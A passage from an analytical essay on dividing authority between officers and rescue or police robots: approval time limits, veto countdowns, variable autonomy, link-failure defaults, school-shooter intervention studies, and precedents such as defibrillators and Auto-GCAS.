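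Suppose the robot's error rate is 5%, the officer's is 2%, r is 0.5% and W is 1. Approval is then better if it takes less than 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6 seconds. But automation bias may lead the officer to copy the robot. If she does so in 60% of cases, her overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8%, and the limit falls to 2.4 seconds.

Someone who thinks using force on an innocent person is three times as bad as letting a victim die would set W to 3, which triples both limits.

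| Officer | Limit if W is 1 | Limit if W is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every case herself | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Copies the machine in 60% of cases | 2.4 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

These numbers are invented, and realistic ones could be very different. Suppose instead that the robot is deciding whether to lift the beam off the trapped man, whose risk of dying rises by one percentage point every ten minutes. With the same error rates and a W of 1, a rescue officer could take up to half an hour to approve the lift.

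The formula also implies, oddly, that the less harm a weapon does, the weaker the case for requiring an officer's approval during a deadly attack. If spraying the wrong person with pepper gel is only a twentieth as bad as a death, W is 0.05 and the officer has 0.3 seconds to decide.

The formula leaves out justified force that the officer wrongly refuses. If this happens in 2% of cases, and half of these refusals lead to a death, the six-second limit falls to four. The formula also treats her error rate as fixed, although she would probably judge better after a longer look. W is a moral judgement that engineers can't measure. People who agree with Sparrow that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself may reject the trade-off entirely.

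### Acting unless someone objects

With a veto, the officer is on the loop, and the robot gives her a fixed time to object. This limits the delay, but she may not decide in time. Suppose the robot waits three seconds and she decides within that time in 70% of cases. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 emergencies with the same error rates and added risk per second as before.

| Design | Wrongful uses of force | Deaths from delay | Total |
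|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Officer's approval, taking six seconds | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Three-second veto | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Three-second veto, but the officer copies the robot in 60% of her decisions | 42 | 15 | 57 |
| Three-second veto, but the link is down | 50 | 15 | 65 |

A veto can therefore do better than either the robot alone or requiring an officer's approval, so hybrids don't always combine the weaknesses of human and autonomous control. But a veto does combine them when the officer mostly copies the robot or the link is down, because victims then wait three seconds and usually get the robot's decision anyway.

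Designers can avoid the worst case by cancelling the countdown when the link fails, so that the robot either acts at once or withholds force. The officer's copying is harder to detect, but the police could measure it by slipping staged mistakes into training exercises and counting how many she stops. If she stops few, they should improve her view of the scene or stop claiming that she is a safeguard.

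### Authority that shifts by rule

Under variable autonomy, a robot's level of autonomy changes with circumstances during a mission. Reinmund and colleagues distinguish this from fixed designs, in which engineers choose the level in advance. They also explain an older distinction between shared control, where the human and the computer are active at the same time, and traded control, where they take turns. A robot that steers around rubble while its operator sets the direction is sharing control with her. If the operator lets go and the robot drives itself to the next room, they have traded control.

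Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, show how a robot can decide when to trade. Twenty people guided a simulated robot to a disaster victim and back, either steering it or clicking on a map and letting it drive there. For half of them, only the human could switch between these modes. For the other half, the robot could switch too ("mixed initiative"), in the following way:

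1. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal.
2. The software compares this with the robot's actual speed.
3. If the gap suggests that whoever is driving is struggling, the software switches control. The researchers had tuned this rule using switches that earlier operators had made to improve performance.
4. An alarm, a voice and a message on the screen tell the operator about the change.

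In each run, the researchers disrupted the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds and distracted the operator with a puzzle for another 30, so each drove badly for part of the run. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the robot averaged 4.71 with mixed initiative and 4.39 when only the human could switch control, a difference that was not significant. Over five runs, trust rose significantly with mixed initiative, from 4.6 to 4.9, while the other group's rise from 4.35 to 4.55 could be due to chance. The increases were similar and each group had only ten people, so this is poor evidence that letting the robot switch control made trust grow faster. The results do suggest that people can trust a robot that sometimes takes the controls from them, at least in a simulation.

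A robot could safely take over the driving when its operator is slow, but it should never take over the decision to use force for that reason. An officer might stop the robot because she isn't sure that the man is the attacker, and software that measured only speed would treat her hesitation as a failure and take over.

Authority can also shift from the robot to the operator. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a firefighting robot with an arm that would estimate its confidence in each task, for example from the probability of a collision. If its confidence fell, the robot would reduce its autonomy or advise the operator to take over, and explain why. The researchers considered full autonomy unworkable because emergency crews did not accept it and automated skills still fell well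 short of human ones.

This design works only if the robot can detect when it is likely to be wrong. If it classifies an umbrella as a rifle with 99% confidence, it won't refer the decision to a human.

When a robot hands over control, the operator may not be ready. Reinmund and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. A robot that works well for an hour may then hand over control at the hardest moment, to an operator who has stopped following events.

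Experimental evidence supports this worry. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared robot-initiated and human-initiated switching in a simulated office. People worked more efficiently and with less effort when the robot chose when to switch, but they were less aware of the situation than when they chose for themselves.

Efficiency may matter more than the officer's awareness while a robot is searching empty rooms, but awareness matters more before a decision about force. The robot should therefore hand over control early. For example, it could give the officer the controls when it first detects someone with a weapon, rather than when it is about to fire. This takes some of her time, but she will have been watching the person before she has to decide whether to use force.

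### When the link fails

Stopping is a safe default when a robot controls a gun, but not for all of its other tasks. The table lists suggested defaults for several tasks, which designers would have to test in each setting.

| What the robot is doing when the link fails | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming a weapon | Hold fire | Nobody can check the target |
| Pulling a wounded woman to the exit | Keep going | Stopping leaves her in danger |
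| Holding up a beam with a jack | Hold the jack still | Moving it could crush the man underneath |
| Flying above pupils | Move away and land | A drone that switches off could fall on them |
| Searching empty rooms | Return to the last place with a signal | The rescue team needs its pictures |

Under these defaults, the robot that meets a man with a rifle would hold fire and keep pulling the woman out. It could also put itself between them and sound a siren. She could still be killed, even though she might have survived if the robot had shot him.

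If the robot may not fire when it loses its link to the operator, a gunman with a radio jammer could stop it from firing. But letting it fire would be worse, because any fault in the link would turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. If thick walls or flat batteries cut the link 50 times for every time an attacker jams it, the robot would usually gain the power to kill by accident. A police force that feared jamming could add a second link on another frequency, or a cable, before it considered letting the robot fire alone.

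The design also needs a rule for slow links. If the video reaches the officer two seconds late and her answer takes another half-second to return, the robot will act on a scene that is 2.5 seconds old, plus the time she took to think. Each approval should therefore include the time of the picture she saw, and the robot should reject the approval if that picture is too old. If the link fails completely, the robot should request a new approval when the link returns instead of using an earlier one.

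### A robot that delays a school shooter

A robot can save lives in an attack without deciding to use a weapon. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) examined whether a robot could distract and slow down a school shooter until police arrived. Robots already in the building for another purpose, such as cleaning, would respond to an alarm and use the school's cameras to find the shooter.

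In the study, 150 male participants played the shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School and tried to shoot as many people as possible in five minutes. In most versions, an autonomous robot on each floor predicted where the shooter would be in five seconds and raced there. In another, the robot followed five metres behind the shooter. The robots also differed in whether they used a siren, lights and smoke. The comparison group without a robot came from an earlier study.

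| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Races ahead, with no siren, lights or smoke | 32.1 |
| Races ahead, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Follows behind, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Races ahead, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The most disruptive robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. This result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the average effect of having any robot did not. Adding smoke to a robot with a siren and lights made a clear difference, while adding the siren and lights to a silent robot did not.

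The smoke probably worked by hiding victims rather than by drawing the shooter's attention. Participants looked at the robot about as much when it had a siren, lights and smoke as when it had none (10.1% of the time compared with 9.6%). Smoke could also hide the exits from pupils and the shooter from the police. The study didn't measure whether the smoke slowed people's escape, and the virtual pupils followed a script.

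The simulated robots also had perfect sensors and knew where the shooter was. A real robot might chase a fleeing pupil, and a real shooter might learn to ignore the robot or destroy it. The study didn't compare autonomous robots with remotely operated ones, so it doesn't show that autonomy caused the benefit.

It shows how fast an operator might have to be. Without a robot, participants shot someone about every 8.5 seconds. If each victim counted as a death, r would be about 0.117 rather than 0.005, and the time limit for approving force would fall from six seconds to a quarter of a second. With the most disruptive robot, the limit would still be half a second. A five-second delay by an officer would be justified only if W were about 20 without the robot, or about 10 with it.

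These figures are extreme, because the participants' only aim was to shoot people and many real victims survive. Still, they suggest a useful division of authority. The robot could sound its siren and block a corridor as soon as the alarm went off, while an officer decided whether to use force. Sounding a siren at the wrong person does little harm, so it needs no approval, and it may save lives while the officer decides. Smoke is a harder case because it can endanger the pupils the robot is meant to protect.

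### Machines that already act alone to save lives

People already let some machines make urgent life-and-death decisions. Automated external defibrillators, common in stations and schools, treat people whose hearts have stopped pumping. The device reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and decides whether an electric shock could help. If so, many models tell the rescuer to press a button to give the shock. Fully automatic models give it themselves after warning people to stand clear.

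In defibrillators with a shock button, the machine decides whether a shock is justified and the person decides only when it is safe to give one, which reverses the usual division of authority. The machine prevents a panicking rescuer from shocking someone who has only fainted. The chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without resuscitation or a shock, so taking five seconds to press the button lowers it by less than one percentage point. Those seconds let the rescuer make sure that nobody is touching the patient.

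Designers could apply this arrangement to a police robot by requiring approval from both the software and the officer before it uses force. This would resemble Arkin's ethical governor. An angry officer couldn't use the robot on someone plainly unarmed, provided the software correctly classified that person as unarmed. But a wrong refusal by either would also stop the robot from using force, which could leave more victims unprotected.

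The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further and takes control from the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn or are concentrating on something else and don't notice they are about to hit the ground. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up sharply and returns control. The air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

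The system's designers made avoiding harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second and, unusually, preventing a crash only their third. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. It rarely interferes with pilots who fly low on purpose, and they can override it when it does.

Pilots seem to trust Auto-GCAS. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots and found that they generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, though with some healthy scepticism. Their trust is better evidence than that of people watching a video, because the pilots risk their lives with the system. However, the air force fitted it to their aircraft, so some reliance on it comes with the job.

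Defibrillators and collision avoidance are encouraging precedents for rescue robots but weak ones for robots that use force. Both systems try to save the person they act on, who will probably die without help. They also rely on things sensors can measure well, such as a heart rhythm or the height of a mountain. A police robot has to interpret what a stranger intends, and a mistake may kill someone who was in no danger until the robot arrived. The trapped man's case falls in between. Like the pilot, he benefits if the robot acts correctly, but no sensor can determine for certain whether the roof will hold.

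### Triage when experts disagree

Even experts may disagree about which patients to treat first. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to study whether people would let algorithms make such decisions. Its researchers compare the algorithms' choices with those of experienced people, rather than with one correct ranking, and ask whether people are more willing to delegate to algorithms whose choices match their own priorities.

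Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether software can adopt such priorities. They wrote 62 medical scenarios involving six attributes of decision-makers, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that people's past conduct affects what they deserve. They found that instructions could shift the choices of several language models towards a given attribute without retraining. This is evidence that software can imitate a set of priorities in written scenarios, but not that it can examine patients or that a medic would be right to rely on it.

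The work suggests a hybrid in which people choose the principles before an emergency and the machine applies them during it. A hospital could decide in advance whether a wounded attacker should wait behind his victims, then let software rank 200 casualties in seconds while nurses check the close cases. Doctors could debate the principles without a patient dying in front of them, and the public could object before anyone got hurt.

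Software that matched one medic's priorities would be less reassuring. A medic who blames drunk drivers for their injuries might trust software that treated them last, and the software might then spread her prejudice to every ambulance in the city. Even if every medic who used it agreed with its choices, the public would have good reason to ask whose priorities it was based on.
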